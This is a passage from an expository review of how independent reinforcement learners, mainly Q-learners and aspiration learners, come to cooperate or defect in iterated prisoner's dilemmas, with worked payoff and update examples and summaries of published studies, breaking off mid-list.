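# Independent reinforcement learners in iterated prisoner's dilemmas and sequential social dilemmas

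## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the independent learner

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The game has become a standard way to test what two programs learn to do when they play each other thousands or millions of times, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. Neither program has a model of how the other learns, and neither is rewarded for cooperation itself.

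People played the repeated game before programs did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play the dilemma 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

Published results differ on whether learning programs cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents tended towards non-cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of learners that reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on how fast they learn and how much weight they give to the future. *Self-Play Q-Learners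 Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a learner moves from constant defection to cooperation. These results mostly don't contradict one another, because the learners differ in what they remember, how they explore and whether they are two separate learners.

### The payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator receives T (temptation), and the cooperator receives S (sucker's payoff). Each player receives R (reward) after mutual cooperation and P (punishment) after mutual defection. These rewards must satisfy T > R > P > S. For the repeated game, researchers usually add 2R > T + S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that this second condition makes mutual cooperation better than an even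 mixture of exploiting and being exploited. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns defecting as by always cooperating.

Two sets of numbers serve as examples throughout.

| Payoff | Standard game | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | b = 3 |
| R | 3 | b − c = 2 |
| P | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | −c = −1 |

In the donation game, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, with b > c > 0. Both payoff conditions follow from these inequalities. The ordering becomes b > b − c > 0 > −c, and the second condition becomes 2(b − c) > b − c, which holds because b > c.

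Suppose the game is played once and the partner cooperates with probability q. In the standard game, defecting earns 1 + 4q on average and cooperating earns 3q, so defecting is ahead by 1 + q. In the donation game, defecting is ahead by c whatever the partner does. Defection therefore dominates in both games, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for defecting, both present in the prisoner's dilemma. Greed (T > R) is the pull towards exploiting a cooperator, and fear (P > S) is the wish not to be exploited.

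### What repetition changes

Repetition matters because players can base each choice on what happened in earlier rounds. In theory, this doesn't help cooperation much if both players know which round is the last. Defection dominates in the final round, so nothing that happens there can reward earlier cooperation. The same argument then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first.

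An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round from which players can reason backward. The standard way to value its rewards is to multiply each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every round of delay. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives an equivalent interpretation in which the game ends with probability 1 − γ after each round. With γ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and a constant reward of x per round is worth x/(1 − γ), or 10x, in total.

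If both players in the standard game with γ = 0.9 follow grim trigger, they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Continued cooperation gives each player a discounted return of 30. A player who defects gets 5 immediately and at most 1 in every later round, for a return of at most 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Neither player gains by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium, though how large γ must be depends on the payoffs and the strategy. Always defecting is also an equilibrium. Each player then has a return of 10, and one who cooperates for a single round gets 0 instead of 1 in that round without changing the partner's later behaviour.

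Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not rule out mutual defection. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) consider memory-one players, who can condition only on both players' actions in the previous round. With two possible responses to each of four possible previous rounds, there are 16 deterministic strategies and 256 strategy pairs. Only three strategies can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players chose the same action last round and otherwise defects. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not among them.

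The learning process determines which of these equilibria, if any, a pair of learners reaches. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the stag hunt. Two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes for a hare earns 2 or 3, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 0. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But early in training the partner acts more or less at random, and against a partner who picks either option with equal probability, the stag earns 2 on average and the hare 2.5. Both learners can therefore come to choose the hare, and then neither gains by switching to the stag alone.

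In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner who flips a coin every round doesn't reciprocate, so cooperating now doesn't make the partner more likely to cooperate later. With the standard payoffs, defecting against this partner averages 3 per round and cooperating averages 1.5. Bertrand and colleagues note that when a learner and its copy both choose at random, always defect is the only policy consistent with the resulting value estimates. Early experience therefore tends to favour defection, and cooperation has to come from something else, such as later experience with less random partners or favourable starting values.

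### How a Q-learner learns

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced for a single agent. The agent keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for every combination of a state and an action. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. After each round the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

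Here s is the state before the round, a is the action taken, r is the reward received and s′ is the state that follows. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, so the term represents the agent's current estimate of the best value it can get from s′ onward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. For a memory-one learner, the state is the pair of actions from the last round. A memoryless learner has only one state, so its table has two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

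A single update shows why memory matters. With the standard payoffs, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, suppose that a memory-one learner's table holds 20 for cooperating and 19 for defecting after a round of mutual cooperation. The learner defects, its partner cooperates, and it receives 5. The new state is "I defected, my partner cooperated", where the best entry in the table is 12. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, which is 3.2 below the old estimate, so the entry for defecting falls from 19 to 19 − 0.32 = 18.68. Although 5 is the highest payoff in the game, the estimate for defecting fell because defecting led to a state with a low estimated value.

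A memoryless learner with the same two estimates that plays the same round returns to its only state, where the best entry is still 20. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so the value of defecting rises to 19.4. This learner can detect the consequences of exploitation only through slow changes in its partner's average behavior.

Each update changes only the entry for the action taken, so the entry for an action the agent has stopped choosing stays the same, however inaccurate it has become. The scale of the Q-values varies with convention. Meylahn and Schäfer, for example, multiply rewards by one minus the discount factor, which keeps every Q-value between S and T. In games with too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the values instead.

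### Choosing actions

An agent that always took the action with the higher Q-value might never discover that the other action had become better. Learners therefore have to explore, and two rules for doing so are common.

Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action it rates higher and takes the other at a rate set by ε, which papers define differently. Meylahn and Schäfer define ε as the probability of choosing at random between the two actions, so the agent takes the lower-rated action with probability ε/2. Bertrand and colleagues define ε as the probability of taking the lower-rated action. An ε of 0.1 therefore means 5% deviations in the first paper and 10% in the second.

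The Boltzmann or softmax rule makes the choice depend on how far apart the Q-values are. The agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + exp((Q(D) − Q(C))/τ))

where D and C stand for defecting and cooperating. At τ = 1, equal values give 50% cooperation, a lead of 1 for defection gives about 27%, and a lead of 5 gives about 0.7%. A higher temperature pulls these figures back towards 50%.

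The rules differ in two ways that affect cooperation. An ε-greedy agent can switch from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when its estimate for cooperating rises slightly above its estimate for defecting, whereas a Boltzmann agent shifts gradually. The ε-greedy agent also keeps testing its lower-rated action at a fixed rate, while a Boltzmann agent may test it so rarely that an outdated estimate goes uncorrected for a very long time.

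Policy-gradient methods, the other large family of algorithms, directly adjust the probabilities of actions in small steps toward higher expected reward. An action becomes more likely if it brings more reward than expected and less likely if it brings less.

### Independence and the moving target

An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats every other agent as part of the environment. Its observations may include its partner's actions. A memory-one learner, for example, sees the partner's last move and can respond to it. But an independent learner does not represent its partner as something that learns. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality, in which agents do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning.

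Learning is difficult because the partner is part of the learner's environment and keeps changing its policy. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, defecting in the standard game earns an average of 4.6 per round. If the partner later cooperates only 10% of the time, defecting earns 1.4. For a learner with memory, the partner's policy also affects which state comes next. The values the learner is trying to estimate therefore change as it learns, partly because the partner is adapting to the learner's own behaviour. This is usually called non-stationarity, or the moving target problem.

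Albrecht and colleagues state the conditions under which Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy for a single agent. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (1/k at the kth visit works, but a constant rate does not). The proof also requires the environment's rules to stay the same. A second learner breaks that requirement, so convergence is no longer guaranteed even when the other conditions are met. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, make the same point about the standard prisoner's dilemma, where they find that some pairs of learners oscillate indefinitely.

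The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that independent learners may fail to converge outside some special cases but can still perform satisfactorily in practice. No general theorem therefore gives the outcome for the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have to simulate the learners or analyse the particular algorithm, and settings that would be details in a single-agent theorem can change the result.

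### Two learners or one

Many results about "two Q-learners" concern a single learner playing against itself. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish algorithm self-play, in which the agents run the same algorithm but each learns its own policy, from policy self-play, in which one policy controls both sides. Algorithm self-play is compatible with independence.

Bertrand and colleagues study the second arrangement. Both players read their actions from one shared Q-table, and the first player's experience updates it. Sharing the table removes most of the risk in being the first to cooperate. After mutual defection, both players consult the same row, so they make the same choice unless one of them explores. When the entry for cooperating overtakes the entry for defecting, both switch in the same round and the table records R. With separate tables, a learner that switched first would receive S, the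 worst payoff in the game, and would have a reason to switch back.

Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis. They also cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn that relax this assumption. In those simulations, the players alternate between strategies but on average mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. So players can learn to cooperate without sharing a table, though the proof doesn't cover that case. Meylahn and Schäfer give each player its own table.

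The label "independent" can also be misleading. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), all the algorithms described as independent train one network on the experiences of all the agents. This may be a sensible way to make training more efficient when agents share a goal, but in a social dilemma it links policies that could otherwise have diverged.

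### What counts as cooperation

The simplest measure of cooperation is its rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. Quite different policies can produce the same high rate. A pair of unconditional cooperators and a pair of grim-trigger players both cooperate 100% of the time, so the rate doesn't distinguish them. The pairs differ when one player is forced to defect for ten rounds of the standard game. Against an unconditional cooperator, the defector collects 50, compared with 30 for cooperating. Against a grim-trigger player, it collects 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A learned response to defection protects cooperation only in the grim-trigger pair.

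Bertrand and colleagues base this distinction on memory. A learner that cannot condition on past actions cannot retaliate, so no threat of punishment supports its cooperation. Such cooperation can still last. In one run by Goll and colleagues, memoryless learners cooperated for about two million steps before cooperation broke down. Stopping that run at one million steps would have made the cooperation look stable.

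Retaliation is also hard to interpret when it does appear. Economists study the same algorithms as price-setters, where cooperation between sellers means collusion against their customers, and have treated price cuts after a rival's deviation as evidence of genuine collusion. Meylahn and Schäfer report an objection from Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin that such patterns may be artefacts of how the algorithms learn, with declining exploration as a key cause. Meylahn and Schäfer keep exploration constant, so the learners never settle permanently, and measure cooperation as the fraction of time the learners spend in cooperative strategies.

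The "default outcome" is what results when each agent learns from its own reward by a standard algorithm, with nothing added to produce cooperation. Every Q-learner needs settings for discounting, exploration and starting values, so these are part of the default. However, a setting chosen because it yields cooperation is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody is trying to produce it. Adding a bonus for the partner's reward or a model of how the partner learns takes an experiment outside the default. A shared Q-table is harder to classify. Researchers often use one for convenience or to make a proof tractable, but it couples the two players' choices, so the results are better evidence about self-play than about two learners with separate interests.

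## Early experiments with learning agents

In the mid-1990s, most research on reinforcement learning dealt with a single agent, or with several agents whose interests were either identical or directly opposed. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests only partly conflict. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) tested a variety of Q-learners in this game against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, and against other Q-learners. The results were mixed, although later researchers have cited the study as showing that learning agents end up always defecting.

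### Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other

All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. A learner that can see the last round faces a single-agent problem with fixed rules, because tit-for-tat's next move depends only on what the learner just did. With the standard payoffs, a learner that always cooperates earns 3 per round, one that always defects earns 5 once and then 1 per round, and one that alternates earns 5 and 0 in turn. Always cooperating beats always defecting if the discount factor γ is above 1/2 and beats alternating if γ is above 2/3, so a sufficiently patient learner does best by cooperating.

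Sandholm and Crites give two reasons why playing another learner was harder. The other learner kept adapting, which made the environment non-stationary. It also started with no knowledge of the game and no policy designed to encourage cooperation, such as tit-for-tat, so it didn't reciprocate at first.

The learners differed in how many past rounds they could see, how long they kept exploring, and how they stored what they learned. Some used lookup tables covering a limited number of rounds, and others used recurrent neural networks, which can in theory retain information from any earlier round. Longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration worked best, although every type of learner had difficulty against other learners. Vassiliades and Christodoulou also got better results from tables in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They suggest that a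 network's ability to generalise from familiar states to new ones is of no use because the game has so few states (even a two-round history has only 16).

Andrew Barto, who led the research project behind the study, called the results mixed in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (1996) and wrote that the learners did not perform consistently against one another. The same project clearly succeeded at controlling elevators. Its learned controllers ran four cars in a simulated ten-floor building and reduced the average wait to 14.4 seconds, compared with 15.1 for the best existing algorithm. Each car had its own controller, but all received the same reward, so having several learners at once doesn't seem to be enough to explain the trouble in the prisoner's dilemma. Barto concluded that games with conflicting rewards would need more sophisticated algorithms.

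### The "always defect" summary

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) cite Sandholm and Crites for the claim that small neural networks tend to converge to "always defect" under ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning. Sandholm and Crites do not mention this convergence in their abstract, and their best learners used tables rather than networks.

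The claim that the agents always defect probably comes from one experiment in Waltman and Kaymak's *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (2006), in which agents with no memory of past rounds always learned to defect. Vassiliades and Christodoulou cite a very different result from the same study, in which both players cooperated 50% of the time in the final rounds of a run of 62.5 million. "Always defect" therefore fairly describes the memoryless learners but not the study as a whole. The language-model experiments by Piche and colleagues are separate evidence and don't depend on this citation.

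In *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, Kimbrough and Lu (2005) ran memory-one Q-learners with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, which they describe as typical settings, similar to those of Sandholm and Crites. For each set of payoffs, 100 pairs played 200,000 rounds. The table gives the outcomes in the last 100 rounds, with R = 3 and S = 0 throughout.

| T | P | Mutual cooperation, ε-greedy | Mutual cooperation, softmax | Mutual defection, ε-greedy | Mutual defection, softmax |
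|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1% | 0% | 97% | 98% |
| 4.75 | 1.25 | 18% | 43% | 76% | 44% |
| 5 | 1 | 35% | 8% | 55% | 75% |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 5% | 76% | 49% |

When the payoff for mutual cooperation was only slightly higher than for mutual defection, the learners almost always defected. With the standard payoffs, in the third row, mutual defection was the most common outcome but far from universal. Kimbrough and Lu describe the results under the two exploration rules as essentially in agreement, which is hard to reconcile with cooperation rates of 35% under ε-greedy and 8% under the other rule. The averages don't show whether about a third of the ε-greedy pairs cooperated steadily or most pairs cooperated occasionally.

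### Aspiration learners

Another early family, aspiration learners, comes from psychology. An aspiration learner has only a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, the payoff above which it treats a result as satisfactory. It does not estimate long-term value. It becomes more likely to repeat an action whose payoff was above that level and less likely to repeat one whose payoff was below it. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published the classic version in 1955, and the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied a variant to social dilemmas in 2002. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated and extended Macy and Flache's work.

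After each round, the learner converts its payoff into a stimulus s between −1 and 1:

s = (payoff − A) / max(T − A, A − S)

It then updates p, the probability of the action it has just taken, using a learning rate l between 0 and 1:

p ← p + l s (1 − p) if s is positive

p ← p + l s p if s is negative

The learner uses nothing but its own choices and payoffs, so it counts as an independent learner.

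Macy and Flache studied a game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and an aspiration level of 2. Exploiting the partner gives a stimulus of 1, mutual cooperation 1/2, mutual defection −1/2 and being exploited −1. If the learning rate l is 0.5 and both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, mutual cooperation raises each player's probability to 0.625. Mutual defection also raises it to 0.625, because both players' payoffs are below the aspiration level. If only one player defects, both probabilities fall to 0.25, because the defector's payoff is above the aspiration level and the cooperator's is below it.

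For two players with the same probability p of cooperating, these changes cancel out on average when (1 − p)² = 3p², which gives p ≈ 0.37. Izquierdo and colleagues call this point a self-correcting equilibrium because learners with a higher or lower p tend to drift back to it. At this equilibrium, both players cooperate in only about 13% of rounds.

The learners also stop changing once both are certain to cooperate, and they can reach that state by luck. If each cooperates with probability 0.9, there is an 81% chance that both cooperate in the next round, which raises both probabilities to 0.925. If only one defects, both probabilities drop to 0.45. The average change is therefore downward, by about 0.06, even though the most likely change is upward. Each further round of mutual cooperation makes another one more likely. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that a pair starting at 0.9 has a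 44% chance of never defecting again. Under the same rule, the chance is less than 1% for a pair starting at 0.5, but the pair can begin a new run of mutual cooperation after each defection. Given enough time, the process converges to mutual cooperation with probability 1.

Flache and Macy (2002) call this kind of lock-in stochastic collusion. They found that it also occurs in the Roth-Erev model, a different learning rule that matches choices to past payoffs.

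Pairs can take an extremely long time to settle into cooperation. With a learning rate of l = 0.5, nearly every pair was almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around a cooperation probability of 0.37 after more than two million rounds. Each round of mutual cooperation closes a quarter of the remaining gap to certainty at the higher rate but only 1/32 at the lower one, so slow learners need a much longer run of mutual cooperation to occur by chance.

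Mistakes also undo the lock-in. Izquierdo and colleagues made players take the wrong action once in 1,000 rounds on average. Pairs with l = 0.5 occasionally stopped cooperating but soon resumed, while pairs with l = 0.25 usually took much longer to resume.

The result also depends heavily on the aspiration level. If A is 0.5, below the payoff for mutual defection, mutual defection is also satisfactory and can lock in, as cooperation can. Pairs that started at 0.9 ended up cooperating about 70% of the time and defecting about 30%. Rare mistakes favour defection in this case, because one mistaken defection is enough to disrupt mutual cooperation, while a pair locked into defection escapes only if both players cooperate in the same round. Macy and Flache's main example eventually ends in stochastic collusion partly because they placed the aspiration level between P and R.

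### Aspirations that move

A learner could instead adjust its aspiration to what it has been earning. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011) uses the rule A ← (1 − h)A + h × payoff, where A is the aspiration and h sets how fast it moves. This makes lock-in harder to sustain. Long spells of mutual cooperation raise A towards R, so cooperating stops being reinforced. Defection stops being discouraged when both players keep defecting, because A falls towards P. Masuda and Nakamura found that Macy and Flache's learning rule produced relatively little cooperation with moving aspirations.

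Masuda and Nakamura got much more cooperation by making the learners react more strongly to the latest payoff. They replaced the stimulus with tanh(β(payoff − A)), where A is the aspiration level. When β is large, even a small difference between payoff and aspiration brings the stimulus close to 1 or −1. With the standard payoffs, β = 3 and their starting aspiration of 2.25, one round of mutual cooperation raises the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to about 0.99, so the pair no longer needs a long run of lucky rounds. Cooperation became high, often within 100 rounds, when β was above roughly 2.7 and the aspiration moved slowly, and it mostly survived even when 10% of actions went wrong. If the aspiration hardly moved, the outcome depended on its starting value.

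These learners did less well against tit-for-tat. They cooperated in about half the rounds and earned about 2.5 per round, whereas constant cooperation would have earned 3. Sandholm and Crites had found the opposite with Q-learners, which learned to play well against tit-for-tat but had trouble when they played each other. Success against a reciprocating opponent therefore doesn't reliably predict how two learners will behave together.

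### Transformed rewards and impatient learners

Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, returned to memory-one Q-learners with lookup tables. They ran 50 trials of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of T = 5, R = 4, P = −2 and S = −3. The learning rate and the discount factor were each set to 0.1 or 0.9. The learners used Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature that fell from about 11 towards 1.

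Some of the learners converted the payoffs into internal rewards of 3.81 for T, 1.76 for R, −44.82 for P and −46.32 for S, and learned from those. These rewards still form a prisoner's dilemma, but an evolutionary algorithm found them by searching for rewards that would make Q-learners cooperate, so learners that use them are not the default case. The relevant comparison is the plain Q-learners in the same experiment.

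| Both learners, α = 0.9 | Mutual cooperation, γ = 0.1 | Mutual cooperation, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed rewards | 97% | 94% |
| Plain payoffs | 69% | 41% |

The size of the transformed rewards probably explains part of their effect. At a temperature near 1, a Boltzmann learner still chooses quite randomly between actions whose values differ by about a point, but a loss of 45 is large enough to outweigh that randomness. The signs also matter, because mutual cooperation brings a small gain and mutual defection a large loss, so zero works much like an aspiration level between P and R. In the most cooperative pairs, the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation settled above zero and every other value below it.

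The benefit of a low discount factor is more surprising. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* reports that stable cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift needs a large discount factor and little exploration. Grim trigger, too, can in theory sustain cooperation only if γ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), a threshold that also appears in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021). A γ of 0.1 is below this threshold for the plain payoffs (1/7, or about 0.14) but above it for the transformed rewards (about 0.04).

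The results against tit-for-tat fit this calculation. With γ = 0.1, the plain learners reached mutual cooperation only 18–25% of the time, compared with 70–76% for learners with transformed rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a high learning rate, the figures were 93% and 99%. But when two plain learners with γ = 0.1 played each other, they cooperated 69% of the time, which the prospect of future punishment can't explain.

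With a learning rate of α = 0.9 and a discount factor of γ = 0.1, each Q-value is close to the last payoff that the action brought in that state. The learner therefore tends to repeat an action that just brought a high payoff and drop one that just brought a low one, much as an aspiration learner does. With γ = 0.9, each Q-value also depends heavily on estimates for the next state, which keep changing as the partner learns.

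The runs were also short. The temperature was still above 2 after 200 rounds, and none of the plain pairs had converged by round 1,000. Their joint earnings were 23% of the maximum over the first 200 rounds and 66% over all 1,000, so both figures come from learners whose behaviour was still changing.

The payoffs were unusually favourable to cooperation as well. Adding 2 to each payoff gives a donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 7. When Vassiliades and Christodoulou tried the standard payoffs with α and γ both at 0.9, the probability of mutual cooperation reached only 12% after 1,000 rounds.

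## Learners without memory

A learner without memory has only one estimate for each action and can't respond to its partner's last move, so it can't play strategies such as grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. In many simulations, two such learners cooperate, sometimes for millions of rounds, although in theory they should end up defecting.

### Why accurate estimates favour defection

Because a memoryless learner always returns to the same state, the discounted future value in its target is the same for both actions. Once the estimates are accurate on average, it cancels:

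Q(C) − Q(D) = average reward for cooperating − average reward for defecting

As in a single round, defecting is worth c more than cooperating in the donation game and 1 + q more in the standard game, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates. These differences don't depend on the discount factor γ, so a patient learner without memory has no more reason to cooperate than an impatient one.

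Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, prove the corresponding result for ε-greedy learners in the donation game. At every exploration rate, mutual defection is the only equilibrium in which each learner's higher-rated action is in fact the better one. It is also stable, meaning that the estimates return to it after a small disturbance. As in Meylahn and Schäfer, a learner takes its lower-rated action with probability ε/2. With b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each learner at this equilibrium cooperates through exploration in 5% of rounds. Defecting then earns 0.15 per round on average, and the estimates settle at 1.5 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating.

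### One cycle, step by step

This argument assumes accurate estimates, but a Q-learner doesn't correct the estimate for an action while it isn't taking that action.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied a game where two players each start with $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally, even if only one player contributed. Apart from a fixed $2 per player, this is a donation game with benefit b = g and cost c = 2 − g. At g = 1.8, the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8.

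The simulations paired two ε-greedy learners with separate tables, using ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. At high values of g, the learners cooperated most of the time, with brief and irregular spells of defection. The following example, with the same settings, shows how such a spell can begin and end. At the start, learners A and B both rate cooperating slightly higher than defecting. In round 1, A explores.

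| Round | Actions (A, B) | A: cooperate | A: defect | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 35.000 | 34.990 | 35.000 | 34.950 |
| 1 | defect, cooperate | 35.000 | 35.006 | 34.915 | 34.950 |
| 2 | defect, defect | 35.000 | 34.930 | 34.915 | 34.875 |
| 3 | cooperate, cooperate | 35.005 | 34.930 | 34.920 | 34.875 |

In round 1, A defects by accident and receives 3.8. Its target is 3.8 + 0.9 × 35 = 35.3, so its estimate for defecting rises just above its estimate for cooperating. B receives 1.8, and its estimate for cooperating falls below its estimate for defecting, so both learners switch to defecting.

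In round 2 both learners defect and each receives 2. Each learner's estimate for defecting drops by about 0.075, while their estimates for cooperating don't change because neither cooperated. Both now rate cooperating higher, so they return to it in round 3. Further exploratory defections will eventually start another cycle.

B switches to defection in round 2 because its estimate for cooperating fell. The switch resembles retaliation, but B has no record of what A did. The learners return to cooperation because each formed its estimate for cooperating mostly while the other was cooperating too, and the spell of defection ends before either has often cooperated alone. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two sets of estimates spontaneous coupling.

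In the simulations, mutual defection became the usual outcome only when g, which sets the gain from cooperation, was low. At g = 1.8, a lone defector gets only 0.2 more than under mutual cooperation, while mutual defection gives each player 1.6 less. The estimated value of defecting therefore rises slowly and falls fast. At g = 1.2, the lone defector gets 0.8 more and mutual defection gives each player only 0.4 less.

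If uneven updating is the cause, updating both estimates every round should remove the cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that it does. A learner that works out what the other action would have earned, and corrects both estimates at the same speed, learns the dominant action in any game that has one, provided that all players keep exploring. In their example, two firms can charge 0.5 or 2 for the same product. The firms earn 1 each at the high price and 0.625 each at the low one, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 while the rival earns nothing. Learners that update only their estimate for the price they charged can stay at the high price, while those that update both estimates always end at the low one. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found this contrast in simulations with 100 possible prices.

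### The pseudo-equilibrium

As the learning rate shrinks, the cycles become smaller and faster, and in the limit they merge into a single resting point where the two estimates are equal. This point is a pseudo-equilibrium, because defecting is still the better action there.

Geng and colleagues work out when it exists in the donation game. Let h = 1 − ε/2 be the probability of taking the higher-rated action and l = ε/2 the probability of taking the other. Let w be the share of time in which both learners rate cooperating higher, and let z be the common estimate multiplied by 1 − γ, which converts it to a reward per round. The estimate for cooperating stays constant if

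w h (h b − c − z) + (1 − w) l (l b − c − z) = 0

and the estimate for defecting stays constant if

w l (h b − z) + (1 − w) h (l b − z) = 0

Each term is a rate of updating multiplied by the average error that an update corrects. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the solution is z ≈ 1.85 and w ≈ 0.97. In the second equation, the estimate for defecting falls about 32 times as fast during mutual defection as it rises during mutual cooperation, so the learners have to spend about 32 times as long cooperating as defecting for the changes to balance.

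Eliminating w leaves a quadratic equation in z:

z² − (b − c) z + b (b − c) h l = 0

It has two distinct real solutions only if b(1 − ε)² > c, which is the same as

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

The larger solution attracts the learners. The limit is about 0.42 for b = 3 and c = 1. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, it is about 0.18 at g = 1.2 and 0.67 at g = 1.8. They note that researchers who study Q-learning in games usually set ε to 0.1 or less, so ordinary settings often fall well inside the range where the pseudo-equilibrium exists.

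The formulas give the following rates for b = 3 and c = 1.

| ε | Time with cooperating rated higher | Rounds in which a learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| 0.3 | 84.6% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25.0% |

At ε = 0.5 only the defection equilibrium remains, and the learners cooperate 25% of the time only because they explore at random. More exploration removes the pseudo-equilibrium because the learners then correct their two estimates at more similar speeds. At ε = 0.1 a learner takes its higher-rated action 19 times as often as the other one, so its estimate for cooperating hardly moves during a spell of defection. At ε = 0.5 the ratio is only 3, so the learner cooperates against a defector often enough to learn how low the payoff is. Its estimate for cooperating then falls before its estimate for defecting has dropped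 below it.

The mathematics depends on the strong assumption that both learners start with identical estimates and learn in very small steps. The two learners then remain identical, so the model describes something close to self-play. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations are better evidence about independent learners, because each learner had its own table and its own random exploration. The model's predicted share of time spent cooperating matched those simulations reasonably well. When the starting estimates differ, the model becomes chaotic but stays near a similar point.

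Identical learners can also reach the defection equilibrium, which exists alongside the pseudo-equilibrium. Their starting estimates determine which of the two they approach, and high enough estimates lead to cooperation.

Banchio and Mantegazza regard the cooperation as a form of collusion, since an observer of a market couldn't distinguish the outcome from that of firms punishing one another under imperfect monitoring. Geng and colleagues attribute it to insufficient exploration and biased estimates. The two views are compatible. Customers pay the higher price whatever the cause, but a pair of learners that depends on wrong estimates may stop cooperating once something corrects those estimates.

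### Unequal learners and defection traps

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, had described similar cycles twelve years earlier, without requiring the two learners to be identical. Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They set ε to 0.1 and γ to 0, so the learners gave no weight to future rewards.

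From low starting estimates the learners settled into mutual defection. From higher ones they could go on indefinitely through four phases, in a pattern that never exactly repeated:

1. Both learners cooperate until exploration makes defecting look better to one of them.
2. That learner defects, and both of its partner's estimates fall.
3. The pair switches rapidly between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection.
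4. The exploited learner starts to defect whatever the other does. The other learner's estimates fall in turn, and both go back to cooperating.

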